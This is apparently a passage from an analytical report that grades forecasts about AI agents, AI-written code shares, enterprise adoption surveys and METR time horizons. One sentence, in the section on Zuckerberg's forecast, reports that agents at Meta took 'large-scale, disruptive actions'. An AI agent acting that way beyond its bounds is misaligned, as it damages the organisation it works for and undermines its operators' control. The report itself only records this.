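Leaders can also help bring about what they predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has forecast how much code AI will write, and his engineers choose how much of their code Claude writes. The AI safety group Redwood Research pointed out in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that staff may use AI as much as possible just to learn how, or to test their own product. That raises the share of code AI writes without raising output nearly as much.

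AI companies also gain from optimistic forecasts, because a company that seems close to automating office work will find it easier to attract investors and customers. Redwood Research thought Amodei had an incentive to make progress look fast and his predictions look right. It added that Anthropic also needs people to trust what it tells them about the risks of AI, and that this trust suffers when a failed forecast isn't retracted.

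### What came out, and who could use it

| Released | Product | First users |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI), a reasoning model | Paying ChatGPT subscribers |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI), which uses websites through its own browser | US subscribers at $200 a month |
| 2 February 2025 | Deep research (OpenAI), which searches the web and writes a report with sources | Subscribers at $200 a month |
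| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic), which writes and runs software | Programmers, as a research preview |
| 9 July 2025 | Comet (Perplexity), a web browser with a built-in agent | Mostly subscribers at $200 a month |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI), which combines Operator and deep research | Subscribers, from $20 a month |
| 21 October 2025 | Atlas (OpenAI), a browser built around ChatGPT | Mac users, with the agent for subscribers only |
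| November 2025 | OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent on the user's own computer | Anyone able to install it |
| 12 January 2026 | Claude Cowork (Anthropic), which does office tasks with the user's files | Mac users paying at least $100 a month |

The first agents did small tasks. Axios thought OpenAI's demonstrations of Operator showed only slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order groceries. Later products got more access to people's files and accounts. By August 2026, ChatGPT could search a Mac user's text messages and send replies, according to the AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the news page of a website that grades AI predictions.

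OpenAI and Anthropic kept to their dates partly because they could decide what counted as a release. A "research preview" lets a company launch an unreliable product to a few customers who have chosen to try it. Apple and Amazon, by contrast, had promised agents to the general public.

### Siri and Alexa

In June 2024 Apple presented a new Siri that would take actions inside apps and use a person's messages and email to answer questions such as when their mother's flight was landing. Apple said these features would arrive over the following year. In March 2025 it announced that they needed more time, and they were still missing at the end of 2025, about six months overdue. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company had a working version that wasn't good enough to release. In January 2026 Apple said a version built on Google's Gemini models would come that year.

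Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa based on a language model in September 2023. It presented the product again in February 2025 as Alexa+ and began gradually giving customers access a month later. Alexa+ became available to everyone in the United States in February 2026, more than two years after the first demonstration.

Both companies were replacing an assistant that people already relied on for timers and lights. A new version that booked taxis but sometimes failed to turn off the kitchen light would have annoyed many users. OpenAI had no customers who relied on it for such tasks when it released Operator.

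### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

Journalists soon dropped the "may" from Altman's forecast. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* opened with the claim that agents "will" join the workforce, although it also quoted Altman's sentence. VentureBeat used "will" in a subheading. Much of the later argument has been about this firmer forecast rather than the one Altman made.

Weil made his own forecast at least twice. At Davos in January, he mentioned filling out forms and making restaurant reservations, tasks that Operator could soon attempt. In March, when Operator was already on sale, he was still saying that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to doing things. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* also quotes him wondering how many agents a person could have "off solving problems for you". The March forecast fairly describes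 how some programmers came to work, but people in most other jobs got little comparable that year.

Cal Newport based his case that the year of the agent failed mainly on this gap. He said that agents had become very good at programming and that the industry reasonably expected the skill to carry over to other work, but it didn't. Nobody produced an equivalent of Claude Code for other jobs. He took Altman to mean that people would assign projects to an agent as they would to an employee, and he contrasted that with ChatGPT agent's prolonged difficulty using a drop-down menu. He also recalled that Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff had promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

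Newport is right about most kinds of work. But he dated the rise of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to "previous years", although Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI released the Codex agent that May. They were the main success of the year he was judging, and he treated them as background. A week before his post, The Conversation (2025) published an article whose headline began "AI agents arrived in 2025".

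The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Altman's forecast as "missed", which treats his "may" as a commitment. By mid-August 2026 the site had settled five of its twelve forecasts. Only one was a hit, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders (Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk). The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than average, so its results aren't a fair estimate of how often company forecasts fail.

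A small prediction market, *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents*, used a much stricter test. It would resolve "yes" if there were mass layoffs of knowledge workers that news networks blamed on AI, or if American total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by more than 5%. That figure usually grows by about 1% a year. Traders put the chance of "yes" at 10%. Agents could have changed many companies without coming close to meeting either condition.

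### The reply from programmers

The best reply to Newport is that agents did change one profession, starting in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025. Redwood Research estimated that Claude was writing about half by October. The lines of code each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure was eight times the 2024 level.

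Anthropic warned that this measure almost certainly exaggerates the gain because it counts quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high. Even a much smaller gain would "materially change the output" of a company. But Anthropic makes the agent, employs experts in using it and sells software, so this is close to the most favourable case.

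Evidence from other companies is much weaker. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own research had found no correlation between how much companies used AI and their revenue per employee. The same research showed business use of OpenAI's models almost perfectly flat from October to December 2025, then growing steeply from January 2026. Altman's year ended just before the steep part. (Some of the flatness may reflect competition, because Claude Code was spreading fast through companies in those months.)

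AI didn't have much visible effect on workers as a whole either. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the Americans most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Another Stanford study, which the AI Forecast Ledger lists as evidence on Altman's forecast, found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen 19% relative to other occupations. Both findings could be true if companies have hired fewer beginners and kept their experienced staff.

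Altman himself said on a podcast in August 2026 that he avoided using Codex for his own work and didn't really know what would change that.

### The arrival tests, product by product

| Product | Demonstrated | Released | Widely used | Reliable without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | September 2024 | During 2025 | Not applicable, as they take no actions |
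| Coding agents | 2024 | February 2025 | Among programmers, from mid-2025 | Not in 2025 |
| Agents that use websites | October 2024 | January 2025 | Not in 2025 | Not in 2025 |
| Siri that acts across apps | June 2024, on video | Not in 2025 | Not in 2025 | Not in 2025 |

Even a product that works can take a long time to become widely used. In August 2025, eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, Altman said that fewer than 1% of people on ChatGPT's free plan had been using a reasoning model on any given day. That share rose to 7% within days of the release of GPT-5, which switches to reasoning automatically when a question seems to need it.

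### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made the most precise of these forecasts. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." The first forecast was therefore due between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the second on 10 March 2026.

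In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said programmers would still decide what an app should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He expected them to become more productive for as long as AI couldn't do those tasks, and expected AI to take over the tasks eventually. He was not forecasting the end of programming jobs within the year. Fortune (2025) introduced the forecast as one that could kill thousands of jobs.

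He based his forecasts on trends. In 2019, models could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and he and his colleagues had correctly expected that more computing power and data would make them useful for coding within about five years. He thought the same trends would produce models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in another two to four years, and said he was 70 or 80% confident of that. He gave no confidence figure for the code forecast.

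Whether he was right depends on what counts as "written by AI". Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a booking site show prices in euros. Of the 400 lines in the finished change, the agent wrote 300, the programmer typed 50, and an ordinary software tool generated 50. The programmer then merges the change into the code that the whole company shares.

- The agent wrote 300 of the 400 merged lines, or 75%.
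- If the tool's lines don't count, it wrote 300 of 350, or 86%.
- Perhaps the agent also wrote 250 lines of test scripts, which the programmer ran once and deleted. With those included, it wrote 550 of 600, or 92%.

Someone could therefore claim either three-quarters or more than nine-tenths for the same afternoon's work. All three percentages also exclude a person's decision that the site needed prices in euros.

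Amodei switched between these measures. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Benioff that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. Redwood Research concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. It estimated that Claude wrote about 50% of merged code on average, and guessed that the share was closer to 90% if single-use scripts were included. It asked Anthropic to publish a figure and say exactly what it covered.

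Anthropic later did so. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged. Anthropic called this figure conservative because its system misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include some that ordinary tools generated. For example, if those tools generated 10% of all lines and Claude wrote 81%, Claude would have written 90% of the lines that came from either Claude or people. The company's leaders put the figure at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code.

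Other companies were far behind. AI generated about 25% of Google's code in late 2024 and roughly 30% of Microsoft's by mid-2025, as AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, noted at the end of Amodei's twelve months. Google's finance chief put the company's share at about half in February 2026. The 2024 Google figure covered any code that AI generated and an engineer accepted, and much of that was probably autocomplete used while the programmer typed.

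The delays below run from 10 September 2025, the latest date Amodei allowed for the 90%.

| Reading of "90% of the code" | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% by October 2025 | A month at most |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Perhaps near 90% in October 2025 | Probably a month or more |
| All merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | About eight months, or longer if the 80% is not an undercount |
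| Code at Google | About half in February 2026 | More than five months |
| All code everywhere | No reliable measurement | Unknown, but probably longer than at Anthropic |

Measured by merged code at Anthropic, a change that Amodei expected to take at most six months took about fourteen, so the pace ratio (expected time divided by actual time) was at most about 0.43. Redwood Research interpreted his range as a 65% chance of success within six months. On this measure, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

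The last reading in the table is the most natural, since he said "the code" and was describing the world, not his own company. By that standard he was badly wrong. Jessica Taylor, who collects and grades AI predictions each year, marked the forecast false in *2025 in AI predictions* and dismissed the number of lines as irrelevant. That seems too strict, because counting lines is an obvious way to measure how much code someone has written, even though it is a poor way to measure work.

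The twelve-month forecast was more accurate for Anthropic's most enthusiastic staff. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that he hadn't edited code by hand for more than two months. Claude had written all 49 changes he submitted over two days. Fortune (2026) reported that he put Claude's share of the code across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", well above the figure the company measured four months later. The difference may come partly from what the measurement misses and partly from whom Cherny works with.

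That same month, at Davos, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of what software engineers do. This is a much larger claim than his 2025 one, because it includes the design decisions he had then left to people. His forecast would put this between July 2026 and January 2027.

### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. In April he made a forecast that was easier to check, guessing that AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on its own AI within 12 to 18 months. He said he didn't mean autocomplete. The 18 months end in October 2026.

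There is no agreed test for a mid-level engineer, but Anthropic's description of its own staff suggests one. Beginners carry out tasks that others specify, while more experienced engineers receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks of this kind in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Its success rate in November 2025, near the end of the year Zuckerberg had forecast, was therefore about 26%, too low for a mid-level engineer.

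The comparison is rough because a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded and Anthropic's tasks differ from Meta's. Still, it suggests that Zuckerberg was wrong about 2025 and that his forecast was perhaps half a year too early for the company furthest ahead.

In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. His admission is good evidence because he had commercial reasons to say the opposite. A month later the technology site Ars Technica reported that Meta had abandoned a plan to become "AI-native" and cut some teams by 60%. According to the AI Forecast Ledger's summary, agents at Meta had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions".

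### How the sceptics did

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted at the start of 2025 that companies would hype agents all year, and that agents would be far from reliable except possibly in very narrow uses. He was right about agents that book trips or fill in forms. His prediction is harder to judge for coding agents because he did not define "very narrow". Programming is a narrow use compared with all human work, but millions of people do it for a living.

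He also predicted that no single AI system would manage more than four of a list of ten tasks by the end of 2025. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up the list for a bet that runs to the end of 2027. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code with little human help and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Taylor marked this prediction correct, and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. Unlike most executives, he gave a clear forecast with a date, but it was fairly safe because several of the tasks would be remarkable achievements for a person.

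Marcus's larger claim is that language models will never be reliable enough. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he blamed the disappointing results on unreliable technology and said this had been obvious from the start. He told Newport that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". One bad year for web agents doesn't establish his larger claim, and the improvement since then in coding agents, which use the same kind of model, is evidence against it.

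Andrej Karpathy made a more moderate forecast in October 2025, when he criticised the industry's "overpredictions" and said that the "Decade of the Agent" would be a better name than the year of the agent. He thought the remaining problems were difficult but solvable. His intuitive estimate was that solving them would take about a decade, so nobody can score the forecast before 2035.

His complaint that agents didn't work stopped being true much sooner, at least for his own programming. In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his programming himself in November 2025, and that by December agents were doing about 80% of it while he made corrections.

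## How widely are agents used, compared with what analysts predicted?

Karpathy changed how he programs within about two months. Companies are slower, because they have to choose a product, connect it to their systems and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake. The most widely quoted forecasts of how many companies would use agents come from Gartner. Even Deloitte, a consulting firm that makes its own forecasts, quotes Gartner's figures for 2028 in its advice on agents.

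### What planning assumptions are for

Gartner's clients use planning assumptions in budgets and strategies, and Gartner advises clients to base them on the trends that matter most to their plans. A forecast can be good enough for planning even if it is inaccurate. For example, a company that sells payroll software might read that 40% of business applications will have agents by the end of next year and decide to build an agent. It would probably have made the same decision if the figure had been 25%.

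Gartner publishes very little about how it gets its percentages, and its full reports are available only to clients. When Gartner (2025) released three forecasts about agents in June, the only data it cited on companies' investment was a poll of 3,412 people who had attended a webinar. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% said it had invested cautiously, and 8% said it had invested nothing. The rest were waiting or unsure. None of the three forecasts follows from these answers. The announcements about agents also don't give the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score, although Gartner's research notes used to attach them to many planning assumptions, often 0.7 or 0.8.

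The percentages are also suspiciously round. In its predictions for 2027 and beyond, Gartner (2026) says that robots and similar machines will assist 80% of front-line workers at international companies by 2030, and that 80% of organisations will suffer attacks designed to run up their AI bills. It also uses 80% in a prediction about new applications in 2029. Three separate calculations would be unlikely to produce the same number.

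Gartner (2026) describes itself as a partner to senior executives and to "technology providers", so its clients include companies that sell agents as well as companies deciding whether to buy them. Both groups have more reason to pay for advice if the market seems to be changing fast. But one of Gartner's best-known forecasts, that a large share of agent projects will fail, is bad news for sellers.

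### The forecasts

Deloitte published its forecast in late 2024. A few months earlier, Salesforce, which sells customer management software, had set itself a goal for the number of agents.

| Forecast or goal | Published | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce: one billion agents | September 2024 | End of 2025 |
| Deloitte: 25% of companies that use generative AI start agent pilots | Late 2024 | 2025 |
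| Deloitte: the same share reaches 50% | Late 2024 | 2027 |
| Gartner: 40% of business applications have task-specific agents | August 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Gartner: companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | June 2025 | End of 2027 |
| Gartner: 33% of business applications include agentic AI | June 2025 | 2028 |
| Gartner: agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own | June 2025 | 2028 |

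### 40% in 2026, then 33% in 2028?

Gartner published its two forecasts about business applications two months apart, and both releases quote the same analyst, Anushree Verma. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the share of applications with agents will reach 40% in 2026 and then fall to 33% by 2028.

The June forecast started from less than 1% in 2024. If the share rose from 1% to 33% by the same number of percentage points each year, it would be 17% at the end of 2026. If it grew by the same factor each year, it would be only about 6%. The August forecast is more than twice the first figure and about seven times the second.

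Gartner's looser wording, "up to 40%", would remove the conflict, but only because almost any result would satisfy it. The two forecasts could also be about different things, since a "task-specific agent" that only sorts expense claims might not qualify as "agentic AI". However, in the original August release, which it revised on 5 September, Gartner promised agents with "true agentic AI capabilities". If many of the agents in the 40% are not really agentic, Gartner is counting the kind of product it criticizes elsewhere.

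It's also possible that Gartner simply became more optimistic over the summer. If so, it should have withdrawn the June figure.

The September revision also softened other claims. The original said that "almost every" business application would have an assistant by the end of 2025, and the revision changed this to "the vast majority". Hill (2025) reported in *Gartner*, an article published the day after the release, an unqualified forecast that agents would bring in about 30% of business application revenue by 2035. The revised release calls that a best case.

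### A billion agents

In September 2024, Marc Benioff of Salesforce said he wanted his customers to have a billion agents within 12 months (Fortune, 2024). When Salesforce announced Agentforce, its product for building sales and customer service agents, it gave a deadline of the end of 2025 and described the number as a vision. This was more a goal than a forecast, but it can still be checked because it had a number and a date.

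Salesforce fell far short of its goal of a billion agents by any ordinary count. In December 2025 it reported about 18,500 Agentforce deals since the launch, of which about 9,500 were paid. To reach a billion, each deal would have had to produce an average of about 54,000 agents. Gartner estimated that the average Fortune 500 company had fewer than 15 agents in 2025, according to Exame's *Gartner prevê explosão de agentes de IA nas empresas* (2026). If every Agentforce deal had produced 15, the total would have been about 280,000, or 0.03% of the goal.

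Salesforce could get much closer to Benioff's goal by counting differently, for example by counting a new agent every time its software starts a conversation with a customer. A forecast that Gartner made in April 2026 also depends on what counts as an agent. Gartner predicted that the average Fortune 500 company would have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, a ten-thousandfold increase in three years. It is hard to see how that could happen unless companies count short-lived copies of the same program. Even if the forecast came true, the 500 companies together would have about 75 million agents, less than a tenth of what Benioff wanted by 2025.

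### Deloitte was too cautious about pilots

Deloitte predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch an agent pilot or proof of concept in 2025. This was a modest forecast, since a pilot can be as small as three people testing a product for a month. Some of the press coverage made it sound bolder. eWeek's headline, *Deloitte Global’s Predictions Projects 50% Enterprise Adoption Of Generative AI Agents*, described pilots as adoption. TrendWatching's *Autonomous allies for all?* applied the figure to American companies, though Deloitte's own text doesn't limit it to them.

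In a 2025 survey, Deloitte found that 38% of organisations were piloting agents, 14% had something ready to deploy and 11% were using agents in production. If those groups don't overlap, 63% had at least reached a pilot, well above the 25% forecast for that year and also above the 50% forecast for 2027. The forecast was almost certainly too low, although the comparison is imperfect because some pilots may have started before 2025 and the survey wasn't limited to companies that use generative AI. Pilots are cheap, and many companies were already interested. In an earlier Deloitte survey of 2,773 senior staff, reported by FutureCIO, 26% said their organisation was exploring agents to a large extent.

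Deloitte was more accurate about what would happen after the pilots. It noted that only 30% of generative AI pilots reached full production and warned that agents that did well in controlled settings were unlikely to improve a company's results until they became more reliable.

### How many companies use agents

The most detailed public figures come from the consulting firm McKinsey. Its survey asks about agents, meaning AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. It counts a company as "scaling" agents if the company is expanding their use in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. In mid-2025, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents, and a further 39% said theirs had begun experimenting with them.

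A year later, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found rapid growth among large companies and almost none among smaller ones.

| Use of agents, % of respondents | Large companies, 2025 | Large companies, 2026 | Smaller companies, 2025 | Smaller companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 27 | 40 | 21 | 22 |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43 | 33 | 37 | 37 |
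| No agents | 30 | 27 | 42 | 41 |

"Large" here means annual revenue of at least $1 billion. About 36% of respondents work for companies of that size, so the overall share scaling agents must have risen from 23% to roughly 28%. The share of large companies with no agents barely fell, so most of the growth seems to have come from companies that were already trying agents in 2025 and then used them more widely.

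Agents are still uncommon within any one business function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that in 2026, 12% of respondents said they were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The year before, McKinsey (2025) found no function above 10%. A company that counts as scaling agents may therefore have them in only one department.

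Gartner's surveys of chief information officers (CIOs) show faster growth. Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,501 technology executives in May and June 2025, and Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of their organisations had deployed agents. A year later the share was 37%, according to Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026), and another 34% planned to deploy agents within 12 months.

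The executives' plans have predicted adoption fairly well so far. In 2025, more than 60% expected their organisation to deploy agents within two years. If the share had risen steadily from 17% to 60% over that period, it would have been about 38% after one year, almost exactly what Gartner found. Expectations about job cuts were less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

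Deploying agents doesn't necessarily mean that an organisation uses them widely or gains much from them. Gartner found in another survey that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI of any kind across several business units or organised themselves around it. Just 13% of CIOs said AI had brought their organisation significant or transformational value, as IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) reported. McKinsey also found that the share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, even though more of their companies were scaling it.

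The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of businesses, but it asks about AI in general. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then changed the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. Since then the Census figure has been close to a fifth, about the same as the share of McKinsey's smaller companies that are scaling agents. But McKinsey's "smaller" companies can have revenue of up to $1 billion, while most American businesses have a few employees. Companies with no interest in AI are also less likely to answer a consulting firm's survey about it.

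### Why the surveys disagree

In 2025 a reader could have found almost any level of adoption in a reputable survey.

| Survey in 2025 | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Uses agents in production | 11% |
| Gartner, technology executives | Has deployed agents | 17% |
| McKinsey | Is scaling agents in at least one function | 23% |
| Gartner, managers of IT applications | Is piloting, deploying or has deployed "some form" of agent | 75% |
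| Gartner, marketing technology leaders | Is piloting or has introduced agents | 81% |

Part of the gap comes from who was surveyed, because marketing departments adopted AI early, but the definition of an agent matters more. In a two-month survey of 360 managers by Gartner (2025), 75% were considering, piloting or deploying some form of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight.

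In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about 20% of respondents said their organisation was scaling software coding agents, but only 10% said it was scaling agents in software engineering. The figures may differ because some respondents think of a coding agent as a programming tool and not as a system that plans and acts on its own.

Sellers add to the confusion by relabelling other products as agents, a practice called agentwashing. The June 2025 release applies the term to assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed sequence of clicks). Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. Survey respondents usually have only the seller's word for what a product is, so a manager whose supplier has renamed its chatbot may honestly report that the company has deployed an agent. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing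 technology leaders with agents in pilots or production thought suppliers' agents fell short of the promised performance.

An application can also include an agent that nobody uses, even if people use the application every day. For example, a company with 2,000 employees might have ten business applications, four of which gained an agent in their latest update. The company might switch on only one of the four agents, and 50 people might use it.

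- 40% of its applications have agents, which is the kind of share Gartner forecast for 2026.
- A survey would record the company as having deployed agents.
- 2.5% of its employees use one.

All three statements are true, but only the last describes how people work.

Firms sometimes change the meaning of their own results when they repeat them. In August 2026 Gartner reported that 37% of organisations had deployed agents and 34% planned to. By October it had added the two figures and announced that 71% "expect to deploy" agents within 12 months, although more than half of that group already had. Deloitte says in the overview of its 2026 survey that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years. Elsewhere, it makes the stronger claim that 74% of leaders expect their organisation to be using agents "at least moderately" by then.

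### Browsers and shopping

Consumers use agents much less than companies do. The technology news site The Information reported that about four million people a week used ChatGPT agent soon after its launch in July 2025, and that the number fell below one million within months. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so roughly one in 800 was using the agent. Only subscribers could use it, which limited the number from the start but doesn't explain why most people who tried it stopped.

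Researchers from Perplexity and Harvard studied what people asked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to do. More than half of the requests concerned productivity or learning, such as managing email or summarising research. The two largest specific subjects, online courses and shopping for goods, together made up 22% of requests. These early users probably knew more about technology than the average shopper, and the shares don't measure how many people use such browsers.

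Shopping inside a chatbot has had a difficult start. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from some sellers without leaving ChatGPT. The customer still chose the product and confirmed the payment, so it was closer to an assistant than to an agent. Walmart found that people were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's site. In March 2026 OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout and let merchants handle the checkout.

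Shops can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop Comet from making purchases on its site. Retailers that earn money from advertisements and recommendations have little reason to allow agents, which don't look at them. Companies that use agents in their own systems don't face this obstacle, which may partly explain why they have adopted agents faster.

### Due at the end of 2026

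The forecast that 40% of business applications will have task-specific agents is due on 31 December 2026. Exame's *IA agêntica* (2026) repeated it in late October but warned that the figure was still a projection. To measure it, someone would have to list the world's business applications, decide whether a small payroll program counts as much as Microsoft's office software, and check whether each product's agent is really an agent.

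The 40% forecast has a good chance of coming true if any feature that sellers call an agent counts, because such features are easy to add and most large software companies have added one. It looks too high if only products that choose their own steps count. Gartner's estimate in mid-2025 was below 5%, and it thought very few sellers offered a real agent.

### Still open

The forecast that 33% of business applications will include agentic AI by 2028 depends on the same labels and gives sellers two more years. It may also miss some of the most important uses of agents, because an agent that replaces an application doesn't raise the share of applications that contain agents. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

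Gartner's forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 may be too low. If only 30% of generative AI pilots reach full production, as Deloitte noted, a 40% failure rate would be an improvement. Gartner itself estimates that any particular use of AI has a one in five chance of succeeding. It attributed future cancellations partly to rising costs, and there is some evidence for that. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. InfoCom's *Gartner* (2026) reports a new Gartner forecast that companies will exceed their original cost estimates by more than 50% by 2027 if they use agents in IT operations and pay by the amount of text the models process, with no upper limit.

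However, companies don't always cancel failed projects. Only 31% of CIOs told Gartner that they had rules for when to stop a pilot, and only 17% had rules for abandoning low-value AI projects already in use. Gartner now advises clients to get rid of "zombie AI" projects that cost money and deliver nothing. Under the forecast's wording, these projects don't count as cancelled. Companies also rarely announce that they have ended a pilot, so any figure for cancellations at the end of 2027 will probably come from another survey.

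The forecast about work decisions will be the hardest to check, because decisions can be counted in different ways and none of the surveys counts them. If an office manager lets an agent reorder paper every week, that could be one decision, 52 a year, or several a week if the brand and the quantity count separately. Depending on the method, agents could pass 15% of decisions very soon or never.

The best available evidence is on how closely people supervise agents. McKinsey's respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT. Yet in November 2026 Gartner estimated that almost no organisations used agents in IT operations with minimal human involvement, and forecast that 50% would by 2030. In an IBM study that Exame cited, 75% of Brazilian executives had expected agents to be operating independently by the end of 2026.

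## How long and how reliably do deployed agents work without a person?

Others besides those Brazilian executives expected agents to be working independently by now. In the fuller account of OpenAI's five levels, an agent can act on a user's behalf for several days, though OpenAI gave no date for this. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027 in his essay *Situational Awareness*. In a summary by Chris Spoke, a Toronto property developer, a company would take on this worker like a new employee. It would use Slack and other office software and work on large projects for weeks at a time. In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told Axios that AI employees would start working inside companies within a year. They would have their own memories, roles and login details, according to Futurism (2026),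 which revisited the forecast a year later.

OpenAI's wording describes how long an agent runs, while Aschenbrenner's also covers how large a job it can do. The difference matters because an agent that checks an inbox every ten minutes can run for a week without doing more than a minute's work at a time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how large a job AI can do comes from METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It is called the time horizon, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

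1. Collect tasks that a computer can score. The first set had 170, nearly all in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model picks out a certain type of file from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. If there are no usable times, a researcher estimates one.
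3. Have the AI agent attempt each task about eight times, and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 23% for a four-hour task and 80% for a 12-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

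METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time the AI spends on it, although people often take it to mean how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might take 20 minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours.

A model's 50% horizon describes its average success across tasks of that length, and its reliability can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A user doesn't know in advance which kind of task they are giving it.

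### From one hour to 24

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 60 minutes when METR (2026) measured it again on a larger set of 228 tasks. Getting from there to a 24-hour horizon takes about 4.6 doublings. The 24 hours are working time, equal to three eight-hour workdays.

The date depends on how fast the horizon doubles. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are shorter, at four months in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and 89 days on METR's larger set of tasks for models released since 2024. The last column below uses 80 hours, or two working weeks, as the minimum for "weeks at a time".

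| Doubling time | 24-hour horizon | 80-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | October 2027 | November 2028 |
| 4 months | September 2026 | April 2027 |
| 89 days | April 2026 | September 2026 |

Aschenbrenner's date of about 2027 therefore fits the four-month pace but not the seven-month one, at least for software tasks that an agent succeeds at half the time.

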